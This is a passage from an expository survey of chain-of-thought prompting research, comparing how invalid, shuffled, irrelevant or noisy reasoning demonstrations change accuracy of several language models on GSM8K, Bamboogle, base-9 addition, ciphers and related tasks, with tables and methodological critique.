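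The table gives the results for text-davinci-002, with the retained gain in brackets. "Objects" means numbers in GSM8K, and names and other entities in Bamboogle.

| Demonstrated traces | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 (73%) | 39.4 (76%) |
| Objects shuffled | 35.8 (62%) | 37.4 (68%) |
| Wording shuffled | 25.8 (31%) | 32.1 (47%) |
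| Both shuffled (no coherence) | 23.1 (23%) | 33.8 (54%) |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 (53%) | 29.4 (36%) |
| Irrelevant objects | 27.5 (37%) | 34.0 (54%) |
| Both irrelevant (no relevance) | 11.0 (-13%) | 23.9 (13%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence matter most in chain-of-thought prompting and that validity matters much less, a ranking that is clear on GSM8K. A fully shuffled trace is also invalid, since its steps no longer support the answer, so the fairest measure of what order contributes is the 16-point gap between the invalid prompt and the shuffled one. Most of the damage comes from shuffling the words, since the model still reached 35.8% when the equations were in the wrong places but the sentences were in order.

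The zero-shot result makes it harder to call relevance and coherence "key". The model did better with a bare instruction and no demonstrations than with any of the shuffled or irrelevant prompts. It evidently did not need to see relevant, coherent reasoning in order to reason, and the shuffled and irrelevant demonstrations lowered its performance.

### What the model wrote after each prompt

The traces that text-davinci-002 generated explain much of this. After invalid demonstrations, they looked like the ones it wrote after valid demonstrations. In almost every case where the final answer was right, Wang and colleagues found that the model had reached it through sound steps, quite unlike those in the prompt. Its mistakes were also of the usual kinds. The researchers examined 20 questions that only the valid prompt got right and 20 that only the invalid prompt got right, and sorted the errors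 on each side:

| Type of error | After invalid demonstrations | After valid demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20% | 20% |
| One step missing | 35% | 25% |
| Misunderstanding of the question | 45% | 55% |

With 20 errors in each group, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to two questions. If the model had been imitating the bad logic in its prompt, misunderstandings should have been more common after the invalid demonstrations, but they were slightly less common.

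By contrast, after demonstrations with neither relevant numbers nor relevant wording, the model wrote irrelevant traces for 15 of the 20 GSM8K questions that Wang and colleagues inspected. Certain subjects recurred, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, and the researchers suspect these are common in the mathematical text the model saw in training. In the settings with irrelevant objects, the generated traces contained fewer than 60% of the objects in the question, compared with about 80% in the other settings. When the wording of the demonstrations was out of order, the wording of the generated traces was also out of order in 14 of 20 cases.

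The model therefore copied some faults and not others. If the prompt leads it to write about passengers on a bus when the question is about chocolates, it is unlikely to reach the right number, which explains the low accuracy. Invalid demonstrations did not have this effect, because the model replaced their logic with its own. Wang and colleagues point out that this can also be seen as a failure, since someone who wanted the model to produce invalid reasoning would not have got it by showing eight examples. They attribute this result to abilities the model had already acquired in training.

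Relevance and coherence also correlate with correct answers in traces that models write. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) examines GSM8K solutions that contain at least one invalid step. Among these, solutions whose steps were all relevant and coherent were more than twice as likely to reach the correct answer as the rest. This correlation may not be causal, since easier questions could make both more likely. But it is consistent with the idea that one invalid step does less harm than losing track of the question.

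### Wrong answers in the irrelevant demonstrations

All eight GSM8K demonstrations with irrelevant numbers, including Leah's, give a wrong answer, and so do all eight in which the wording is also irrelevant. Seven of the eight invalid demonstrations and all the shuffled ones give the right answer. This difference weakens the comparison between validity and relevance. The lowest score in the experiment, 11.0%, comes from a prompt whose demonstrations are all irrelevant and all give wrong answers.

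The setting with irrelevant wording and the original numbers would separate the two faults, since Leah's answer is still the correct 39. The paper's appendix can't be used to check the other seven demonstrations, because it reprints the fully shuffled prompt under this setting's heading. This must be a printing error, as the two settings have quite different scores (32.8% and 23.1%). If the other seven answers were also right, irrelevant wording alone removed about half of the gain.

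The Bamboogle prompts suggest that wrong answers are not the whole explanation. Three of the four demonstrations with irrelevant names end with a wrong answer, compared with one of the four with irrelevant wording. Yet the prompt with irrelevant names had a higher F1 (34.0 against 29.4), and the gap was wider with PaLM (47.7 against 30.6).

Other researchers have tested wrong answers separately, with conflicting results. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, kept correct traces in GSM8K demonstrations and replaced the final answers with random numbers. With only four or five demonstrations, this made little difference to newer open models such as LLaMA3.1-8B. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a much larger effect from exchanging parts between demonstrations:

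| What was shuffled between demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Questions | 73.8% |
| Traces | 43.8% |
| Answers | 17.0% |

In the last of these prompts, each trace leads to one number and the stated answer is another. Wang and colleagues' irrelevant demonstrations don't have this contradiction. Leah's trace calculates 50 - 29 = 21 and gives 21 as the answer, so the trace and the answer match each other but not the question. Shuffled questions produce a similar mismatch, and they did the least damage. The wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts may therefore have done fairly little harm, but measuring how much would require an experiment with irrelevant traces that end in the right answer.

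### Models with more training on such problems

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more models: text-davinci-003, an improved version of text-davinci-002; PaLM; and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM trained further to follow instructions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, with the retained gain in brackets.

| Demonstrated traces | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
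|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 (73%) | 51.5 (92%) | 31.8 (76%) | 64.4 (101%) |
| No coherence | 23.1 (23%) | 31.0 (40%) | 24.1 (41%) | 64.2 (101%) |
| No relevance | 11.0 (-13%) | 16.2 (3%) | 16.4 (6%) | 64.5 (102%) |

Invalid reasoning lowered text-davinci-003's score by only three points, and its F1 for intermediate steps rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.5. Shuffled and irrelevant traces still hurt its performance. However, when the numbers were irrelevant but the wording stayed relevant, it scored 47.2% and kept 81% of the gain, although all eight demonstrations had wrong answers. For this model, at least, wrong answers in the prompt cannot have lowered the score by more than a few points.

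None of the seven kinds of damage lowered Flan-PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K. It scored between 63.9% and 65.8% with damaged traces, slightly above the 63.8% it reached with valid ones. Its additional training had included arithmetic and factual questions with written reasoning, so it had already been trained on the skill that the demonstrations were supposed to show.

But even Flan-PaLM scored only 21.8% with standard prompting. Adding reasoning traces to the demonstrations tripled its accuracy, regardless of the traces' content. Apparently, answer-only examples led it to answer immediately, while examples with any trace, even an absurd one, led it to reason first.

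Wang and colleagues write that none of the ablations had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, but this is clearer on GSM8K than on Bamboogle. On Bamboogle, the model's F1 fell from 56.9 to between 49.3 and 54.0, losing 14% to 37% of the gain. Some of this drop will be noise, because Bamboogle has only 125 questions, but all seven ablations lowered the score.

The ranking of the faults also differs between models on Bamboogle. Shuffled names harmed PaLM far more than irrelevant ones, with an F1 score of 25.7 for shuffled names and 47.7 for irrelevant ones, but they harmed text-davinci-002 slightly less. On GSM8K, irrelevant numbers were worse than shuffled ones for both PaLM and the OpenAI models. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in training or model size may be responsible. The relative importance of relevance and coherence seems to vary with the task and model. The more general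 finding, that invalid reasoning does less harm than removing relevance or coherence altogether, is more consistent, holding on GSM8K for every model except Flan-PaLM, whose performance did not fall under any of the changes.

All of these results depend on one handwritten set of invalid traces per task. Invalid traces written by other people might do more or less harm, just as valid traces by different writers had different effects on LaMDA. The method also does not suit tasks such as the last-letter task, where every step has the same wording and the order follows the names in the question, so there is little to make incoherent.

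### Invalid reasoning on harder tasks

Critics objected that the evidence came from only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater when the tasks were chosen. Some tasks are algorithmic, such as evaluating logical expressions, and others involve ordinary language.

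Each prompt contained three demonstrations. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted their valid traces from published ones and wrote invalid versions that still reached the correct answers. In one problem, tomorrow is 11/12/2019 and the task is to find the date one year ago. The invalid trace places today in 2018, a year too early, then goes back one day to the correct date, 11/11/2018.

Valid traces did best on average across the 23 tasks, with invalid traces close behind and ahead of standard prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues graph the averages but don't give the numbers, so readers can't calculate exactly how much of the gain over standard prompting the invalid traces kept. They conclude that valid reasoning is not the main reason demonstrations help.

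The average may make valid and invalid traces look more alike than they are. Valid demonstrations improved Codex's performance mostly on the algorithmic tasks, while on the language tasks it improved little or got worse. When valid traces don't help on a task, making them invalid can't remove any benefit, so including such tasks narrows the average difference. Results varied widely across tasks, and none of the three prompts was consistently best.

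Some of the invalid traces also contained a lot of valid guidance. In the published example for logical expressions, the task is to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )". The trace begins with the correct rules, that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or". It then drops one "not" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, and ends by correctly evaluating "not True" as false. A model could ignore the invalid step and still learn how to approach such a problem from the rest of the trace. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the reasoning in their prompts as completely illogical, which is too strong for this example.

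While adapting the published traces, they discovered that three of the tasks already had errors in theirs:

| Task | Error in the published trace |
|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | -41 turns into -61, and -61 times -3 is then given as 123 (it is 183) |
| Following directions | A position is given as (0, 7) when it should be (0, 0) |
| Working out who is lying | "Vina" is misspelt as "Vine" |

The original researchers accepted all three corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues take these slips as a hint that demonstrations can work without being logically correct. The hint is weak because the third slip is only a misspelling and nobody compared the model's accuracy before and after the corrections.

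They had the resources to test only one model, and chose Codex because it had benefited most from written reasoning in earlier results. They wrote each invalid trace once without tuning it, so they expect better-chosen ones would have scored higher. They also did not test irrelevant or shuffled traces, so their results don't show whether Wang and colleagues' ranking extends to harder tasks.

### Chat models and ciphers

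Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) compared valid and invalid demonstrations on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a check in a study on a different subject. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* tested whether a model that had solved a problem would stand by its solution when a user argued for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues used demonstrations to obtain some of the initial solutions, but not in the debates. If the demonstrations had taught the model to solve the problems, it might have lost that ability by the time the debate started. They made the comparison to rule this out.

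| Test | Model | Valid demonstrations | Invalid demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| PrOntoQA | ChatGPT | 76.8% | 74.3% |

The GSM8K experiment reused the invalid traces about Leah and the others. For PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, ChatGPT wrote invalid solutions supporting the wrong answer. ChatGPT was then tested on 600 GSM8K questions and 400 PrOntoQA questions, and none of the differences is large enough to mean much with that many questions.

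The comparison served its purpose, but we can learn little from it about what makes a demonstration effective. ChatGPT often wrote out its reasoning without being asked, and the researchers had added demonstrations mainly to keep its output short and tidy. They also reported no score for standard prompting, so we can't measure how much of any gain over it remains when the reasoning is invalid. Cheng and colleagues later got a similar result with the Qwen2.5 models, which also did well whatever their demonstrations contained.

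Ciphers are a better test of whether newer models ignore bad reasoning, because GPT-4 did need to write out its steps for them. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked it to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With standard prompting, it failed completely at most distances. With one demonstration that decoded a word letter by letter, its accuracy averaged 32%.

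The demonstration decodes "fgnl" as "stay" by shifting each letter 13 places. In one corrupted version, Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters with random ones, so the steps spell "wabi" but the answer is still "stay". In another, the instructions specify a shift of 13 places but the example uses 14. GPT-4 did about as well with either version as with the correct demonstration.

GPT-4's accuracy fell to about the level of standard prompting when each decoded letter in the demonstration was replaced with an asterisk and GPT-4 was instructed to do the same in its own steps. This happened even when it was instructed to think of each letter without writing it down. Wrong letters in the demonstration were harmless because GPT-4 still wrote useful letters of its own, but the asterisks removed the text it needed to assemble the answer. In both corrupted versions, the prompt still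 contained a correct explanation of the cipher, so GPT-4 did not have to infer the task from the damaged steps.

Invalid traces can even raise accuracy if the prompt identifies them as mistakes. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) placed Wang and colleagues' flawed traces next to valid ones and labelled the flawed ones as wrong explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with valid traces alone to 76.0% when they added traces with invalid reasoning, and to between 78.8% and 80.2% when they instead added traces with shuffled or irrelevant parts. The crudest faults therefore helped more than plausible-looking bad logic, the reverse of what one might expect if the model benefited most from seeing subtle errors. The contrastive prompts also had two traces for every question instead of one, so part of the improvement may have come from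 the extra material.

Nearly all of these experiments used eight demonstrations or fewer, but Yang and colleagues varied the number. They made GSM8K traces invalid by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division, while keeping the final answers correct. With four or five demonstrations, the invalid traces worked about as well as valid ones, consistent with the earlier results, but with 40 they halved the model's accuracy.

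## Experiments in which corrupted demonstrations lower accuracy

Accuracy can drop that much with fewer than 40 demonstrations. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) put false numbers into the usual small set of GSM8K demonstrations, and text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 16.5%, below the 26.5% it scored when demonstrations gave only answers. Wang and colleagues had used the same model and benchmark, but their demonstrations with invalid logic preserved most of the accuracy gain.

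### Blanks, false values and missing words

Ye and colleagues treated a trace as a chain of intermediate results held together by ordinary language. They wanted to know whether models use the results or only follow the pattern of the text, so they altered the two parts separately. Leah's trace took these forms:

| Change | Leah's trace afterwards | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| First total blank | 32 + 42 = _, then _ - 35 = 39 | 39 |
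| Both equations blank | There were originally _ chocolates, and now there are _ | 39 |
| False values | 32 + 42 = 62, then 62 - 35 = 27 | 27 |
| Words removed | 32 + 42 = 74, 74 - 35 = 39 | 39 |

Another prompt paired each question with a trace from a different demonstration. The four models were OPT-175B from Meta, the original GPT-3 (davinci), and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with the retained gain in brackets.

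| Demonstrated traces | OPT | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Intact | 32.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| First total blank | 19.0 (50%) | 21.0 (73%) | 12.5 (11%) | 29.5 (10%) |
| Both equations blank | 10.0 (17%) | 16.0 (46%) | 11.5 (4%) | 27.5 (3%) |
| False values | 18.5 (48%) | 17.0 (51%) | 10.0 (-7%) | 16.5 (-32%) |
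| Words removed | 8.0 (9%) | 19.5 (65%) | 14.5 (25%) | 45.5 (61%) |
| From another demonstration | 3.0 (-9%) | 3.0 (-24%) | 1.0 (-71%) | 34.5 (26%) |

Every change lowered every model's score. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test questions. Gaps of a few points therefore mean little, but most of these gaps are much larger. Some details disagree with earlier results. On the same benchmark, equations without words did not help LaMDA or PaLM-62B, while text-davinci-002 kept 61% of its gain with them.

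The most surprising result in the table is that text-davinci-002 lost at least 90% of its gain when the traces had blanks in them, even though those traces contained nothing false and ended with the right answer. The model probably copied the blanks. If it wrote "32 + 42 =" without the total, it had no 74 to use in the next step, much as GPT-4 could not decode a word after writing asterisks in place of its letters. This is a guess, because Ye and colleagues don't print the models' outputs, but their results on the last-letter task support it.

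Davinci kept 88% of its accuracy gain and text-davinci-001 kept 77% when the demonstrations contained false letters ("The last letter of Bill is y"). Each model kept only 15% when the demonstrations left those letters blank. A false letter still shows the model that a letter belongs there, so the model can supply the right one.

On the letter task, text-davinci-002 scored 99.5% with false letters and 100% with blanks or without the words, compared with 16.0% when it saw answers alone. Only traces from other demonstrations lowered its score below that, to 13.0%. Ye and colleagues write that even these unrelated traces can help here, which is true of davinci and text-davinci-001 but not of text-davinci-002. On coin flips, their third task, text-davinci-002 scored 99.0% without reasoning, so there was almost no gain for an ablation to remove. False coin positions lowered text-davinci-001's score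 from 100% to 52.0%, which is about chance and below its 68.0% with standard prompting.

Accuracy on these tasks can drop even when the trace's logic is intact. Wei and colleagues' original coin-flip traces count the flips and check whether the number is odd. OPT gained little from these, so Ye and colleagues wrote new ones that follow the coin from flip to flip. Both sets are valid, but OPT scored 61.0% with the original traces and 94.0% with the new ones, against 51.5% with answers alone. Blanking out part of the new traces lowered accuracy to 71.0% or 84.0%, depending on the part, which is still higher than with the intact original traces.

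Another experiment gives better evidence that the models used the demonstrations as more than a cue to start writing. Ye and colleagues blanked the first step in half of the letter demonstrations and the second step in the other half, so that no demonstration showed the whole procedure. Text-davinci-001 scored 82.0% with this mixture and 85.0% with intact traces. When the same step was blank in every demonstration, it had scored 21.5% or 68.0%, depending on the step. On coin flips, OPT scored 93.5% with the mixture and 94.0% with intact traces. The models could evidently combine steps from different demonstrations, which may also be why one bad demonstration among several good ones often does little harm.

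Ye and colleagues conclude that models "faithfully" follow demonstrated reasoning to some extent. They use "faithfully" to mean that a model does what the prompt shows, not that its generated trace reflects how it reached its answer.

### Extra steps in correct traces

The false values in Ye and colleagues' demonstrations changed the final answer as well as the steps. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They kept every original question, step and answer, and inserted extra steps between the correct ones. Their benchmark, NoRa, has 26,391 questions. The inserted steps are either irrelevant, such as a remark that Earth has five oceans, or what they call inaccurate.

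Two of the five sets of questions ask for sums in base 9 or base 11. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 86 and 57, a solver first adds 6 and 7, which makes 13 in base 10, or one nine and 4 left over, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 makes 14, or one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154. Two other sets ask the model to turn commands such as "walk right twice" into a list of actions, and the last asks about family relations, such as what to call a sister's husband's daughter.

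Zhou and colleagues multiply the noise ratio by the number of original steps and round to the nearest whole number to get the number of noise steps to insert. A base-9 trace has eight original steps, so ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 add two, four and six noise steps. At a ratio of 0.8, noise therefore makes up six of the fourteen steps, or 43%.

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three demonstrations and asked it each of 300 questions per task five times. The table averages the results over the three ratios. The study had no answer-only prompt, so the percentages in brackets measure how much of the improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations remained when the demonstrations were corrupted. The prompt with no demonstrations also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the control that most of the earlier experiments lacked.

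| Task | No demonstrations | Clean traces | Irrelevant steps added | Inaccurate steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 32.1 (64%) | 13.1 (15%) |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.5 (49%) | 8.1 (14%) |
| Commands, same length as in the demonstrations | 8.8 | 32.7 | 25.4 (69%) | 26.0 (72%) |
| Commands, longer than in the demonstrations | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 (71%) | 6.6 (72%) |
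| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.7 (47%) | 32.8 (-126%) |

Accuracy fell less on the family questions (13 percentage points) than on base-9 addition (33 points). But on the family questions, demonstrations with inaccurate steps left GPT-3.5 below the 40% it scored without any demonstrations, while on base-9 addition they were still slightly better than none.

The averages don't show how much accuracy depends on the number of irrelevant or inaccurate steps. One irrelevant step per demonstration left base-9 accuracy at 46.4%, and six lowered it to 25.3%. One inaccurate step lowered it to 34.8%, and six lowered it to 6.2%, about the same as without demonstrations.

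These errors were systematic. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question several times and took the most common answer, base-9 accuracy rose by 15 points with clean traces, to 61.5%, but by only 5 points with inaccurate steps, to 18.5%. Removing the randomness from the model's output did not help either, as accuracy was 61.0% with clean traces and 5.0% at the highest ratio of inaccurate steps.

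### What counts as an inaccurate step

The word "inaccurate" is misleading for the arithmetic tasks. The inserted steps in the published base-9 examples are sums such as 9 + 8 = 17 and 8 + 3 = 11, which are true in base 10. The correct steps also add in base 10 before converting the result. The inserted sums are wrong only if read as base 9. Their more obvious fault is that they are irrelevant to the problem. In one example, 8 + 3 = 11 interrupts the calculation of 64 + 62 just before a digit is written down.

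So the large gap between 32.1% and 13.1% may not measure the effect of falsehood. A stray sum, unlike a fact about oceans, looks like a real step in the procedure. Being close to the subject is not harmful in itself. When Zhou and colleagues varied how similar irrelevant remarks were to the task, accuracy at the highest ratio was 26.6% with remarks on unrelated subjects and 33.0% with unhelpful remarks about base 9. The resemblance to a step seems a better explanation, although no experiment in the paper tests it.

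The traces for the other tasks do contain false statements, but the results conflict. Claims such as "grandson's daughter is brother" in the family traces lowered accuracy far more than irrelevant remarks did. In the command traces, claiming that "jump" means run or that "left" means turn right lowered accuracy no more than irrelevant remarks did.

Zhou and colleagues also gave each base-9 question the trace and answer from another demonstration. Accuracy hardly changed, at 45.5%, so for this task a clear example of the procedure mattered more than a match between question and trace. A similar mismatch had greatly lowered PaLM-62B's accuracy on GSM8K, but word problems need different plans, whereas every base-9 trace shows the same procedure.

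### Stronger models and familiar problems

Google's Gemini-Pro was much better at base-9 addition than GPT-3.5, but it was no less vulnerable to corrupted demonstrations. The table shows results at a noise ratio of 0.5.

| Base-9 addition | No demonstrations | Clean traces | Inaccurate steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 12.7 | 88.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 10.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.9 | 27.5 | 3.7 |

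With corrupted demonstrations, Gemini-Pro kept 11% of its improvement, GPT-3.5 kept 7%, and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, kept none. Gemini-Pro's high score depended almost entirely on its demonstrations, so its score could fall the most.

A small follow-up on other tasks adds GSM8K to the comparison. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to restack blocks, and in the Dyck task, it must close a sequence of brackets correctly.

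| GPT-3.5 | No demonstrations | Clean traces | Noisy traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.7 | 84.3 |
| Blocksworld | 2.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| Dyck | 12.4 | 40.8 | 29.2 |

Noise lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 3.4 points on GSM8K, compared with about 12 on each of the other two tasks. But it erased the whole improvement from demonstrations on GSM8K, while the other two tasks kept about half or more of theirs. Neither measure is very informative for GSM8K, because GPT-3.5 could already do the benchmark and demonstrations improved its score by only about ten questions out of 300.

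### More demonstrations, and demonstrations marked as wrong

Yang and colleagues found that false reasoning in GSM8K demonstrations did little harm until there were many of them, and they saw the same pattern on date calculations. False final answers had a similar effect on both tasks, cutting accuracy by nearly half with 40 demonstrations.

On the coin-flip task, by contrast, false answers lowered accuracy the most, while false reasoning had little effect even when many demonstrations contained it. This is probably because the question has only two possible answers, so swapping every "yes" and "no" creates a consistent new rule. With enough examples the model can follow that rule, as larger models did with inverted labels in classification. Replacing the correct GSM8K answers with random numbers creates no such rule, and accuracy declined more gradually.

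Adding noisy demonstrations can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many of their steps are inaccurate. With few inaccurate steps (a ratio of 0.3), GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy rose from 17.5% with one demonstration to 25.6% with five. With many (0.8), it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding noisy demonstrations should help whenever the first one beats having none. Their results at 0.8 contradict this, because the first demonstration raised accuracy from 7.2% to 11.3%, but adding more lowered it.

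Corrupted reasoning can raise accuracy when the prompt labels it as wrong. Chia and colleagues, who had improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's results with labelled mistakes, also generated such mistakes automatically. Software shuffles the positions of the numbers and names in a valid trace, and the prompt presents the result as a wrong explanation after the right one. With four demonstrations, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle.

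Chia and colleagues did not test the same flawed traces without the label. Zhou and colleagues came closer to doing so on base-9 addition. They added one clean demonstration to three with inaccurate steps, first as an ordinary fourth example and then in Chia and colleagues' contrastive format:

| Prompt for base-9 addition | Noise ratio 0.5 | Noise ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three noisy demonstrations | 10.1 | 6.0 |
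| Three noisy and one clean | 23.4 | 16.1 |
| The same in contrastive format | 31.7 | 30.7 |

The clean example accounts for part of the improvement, and the format appears to account for the rest. Even so, accuracy with the contrastive prompt stayed below the 46.4% reached with three clean demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 43.0% at a ratio of 0.5, by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each noisy trace with the clean one as a guide before it answered the question. Adding a majority vote raised it to 58.7%. GPT-3.5 could therefore remove stray steps when it had a clean trace for comparison, but it often left them in when it had to repair the traces without one.

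### Why the studies disagree

Some drops in accuracy have nothing to do with reasoning. Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions in the GSM8K demonstrations with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the phrase "So the answer is". Scores fell at each stage, but they came from the software that marked correct answers wrong when their format was unexpected, so the demonstrations were mainly helping with format. Ye and colleagues' false values can't have lowered accuracy in this way, because those demonstrations still gave their answers in the usual form.

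The next table compares the main results. "Alone" means accuracy with no demonstrations, which roughly measures whether the model can already do the task. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, it is the accuracy with Kojima and colleagues' instruction to think step by step.

| Experiment | Model | Demonstrations | Final answers | Altered or added statements | Alone | Accuracy, intact to damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
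| Wang and colleagues: invalid logic, GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 8 | Seven of eight right | True sums, wrong plan | 40.7% | 48.5% to 39.5% |
| Ye and colleagues: false values, GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 8 | Wrong | False sum, right plan | 40.7% | 57.5% to 16.5% |
| Ye and colleagues: false letters | text-davinci-002 | 4 | Wrong | False | Not tested | 100% to 99.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues: stray sums, base 9 | GPT-3.5 | 3 | Right | True in ordinary arithmetic | 7.2% | 46.4% to 13.1% |
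| Zhou and colleagues: false family relations | GPT-3.5 | 3 | Right | False | 40.0% | 45.7% to 32.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: swapped operators, GSM8K | Open models such as LLaMA3.1-8B | 4 or 5 | Right | False | Not given | Little change |
| Yang and colleagues: the same | The same | 40 | Right | False | Not given | About half lost |
| Cheng and colleagues: words shuffled, GSM8K and MATH | Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | Scrambled | Scrambled | About as high as with demonstrations | Little change |

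The top two rows use the same model and benchmark, but the demonstrations have almost opposite faults. Wang and colleagues' trace for Leah has correct sums and the right answer but a senseless plan. Ye and colleagues' trace has the right plan but contains an addition error that carries through to the answer. The senseless plan lowered accuracy much less than the addition error did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model mainly learned a method from its demonstrations.

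Accuracy may have dropped because the model copied the false arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues' demonstrations showed it a bad plan, it could work out a better one from the question, but a model that imitates incorrect addition will get the wrong number even with a good plan. However, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's wrong equations did not hurt text-davinci-002's accuracy at all, so false sums alone can't be enough to lower it.

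Another possible explanation is that the wrong final answers lowered accuracy. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Language Models*, Mishra and Thakkar (2023) tested text-davinci-002 with every value in the traces changed but the final answers correct. On GSM8K, the model still did better than with standard prompting, whereas Ye and colleagues' false values had lowered accuracy below that level. On most of the easier sets of word problems, however, Mishra and Thakkar's prompts did worse than standard prompting. Their changes also made the numbers in the traces disagree with those in the questions, so the traces had more than one fault.

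Wrong answers alone can't be enough to cause the damage either. All eight of Wang and colleagues' demonstrations with irrelevant numbers ended with the wrong answer, but their sums were true, and text-davinci-002 still kept 37% of its gain. Perhaps the damage comes from combining false sums with a wrong answer, because then nothing in the demonstration points the model towards correct results. When only the sums are false, the model still has the right answer to guide it.

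One output that Mishra and Thakkar report fits this account. The question was how many pictures go in each album if someone sorts 2 pictures from a phone and 4 from a camera equally into 3 albums. Text-davinci-002 wrote that there were 18 pictures in total, that 2 + 4 = 8, and that 18 / 8 is 2, then gave the correct answer, 2. It had copied the false arithmetic of its demonstrations, so its written sums could not have produced the correct answer. Mishra and Thakkar saw many such cases but did not count them.

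The combination of false steps and wrong answers is not always harmful. Ye and colleagues' letter demonstrations had both, and the same model scored 99.5%. The question in that task gives the whole method, and each step is a simple lookup. In a word problem, the model has to work out the method and keep track of several numbers, which may make it more dependent on its examples. This explanation is conjecture, as is the one for GSM8K.

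The questions or prompts must also have differed between the two experiments, because text-davinci-002 scored about ten points higher in Ye and colleagues' experiment than in Wang and colleagues', with both standard prompting and intact traces. That could not produce a drop of 41 points, but it makes small differences between the two studies meaningless.

None of these groups ran a direct test, which would need only four prompts. Each prompt would keep the right plan for Leah's chocolates and use a different combination of first total (74 or 62) and final answer (39 or 27). Testing the same model on the same questions after each prompt would separate the effect of false sums from that of wrong answers. Checking the sums in the generated traces with a calculator would show whether the model had copied the errors.

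Experiments have isolated some of the other differences. Yang and colleagues changed the number of demonstrations while keeping the model, task and type of fault the same, and Zhou and colleagues did the same with the number of stray steps. Both numbers clearly affect accuracy. The evidence on marking mistakes is good but less complete, because Zhou and colleagues tested it with only one model on one task.

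The effect of a model's existing ability at the task is less clear. GPT-3.5 lost few points on GSM8K and many on unfamiliar tasks, and scrambled demonstrations hardly changed the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on mathematics they could already do. But those tasks differ in more than familiarity. A cleaner test would insert the same stray sums into demonstrations of ordinary and base-9 addition. Existing ability limits how much good demonstrations can help, but it does not guarantee protection from false ones. Text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 on family relations both did worse with false demonstrations than they could with none.

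## Why a wrong demonstration can still work

When prompted with eight worked problems whose plans made no sense, text-davinci-002 still wrote sensible plans for new problems. It could not have learned to do this from the prompt, so it must already have been able to. The main explanation for results like this is that a demonstration shows the model which familiar task to do and what the output should look like, while the skill comes from training. A trace with bad logic can convey both the task and the format nearly as well as a good one. Leah's invalid demonstration, for example, still shows a word problem about chocolates followed by a few lines of arithmetic and a number.

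Min and colleagues had proposed something similar for classification. In reasoning, the explanation fits the results for Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on written arithmetic and solved GSM8K problems equally well however its demonstrations were damaged. The explanation also implies that a capable model should need no demonstrations, as long as something else in the prompt makes the task clear.

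### Inferring the task from examples

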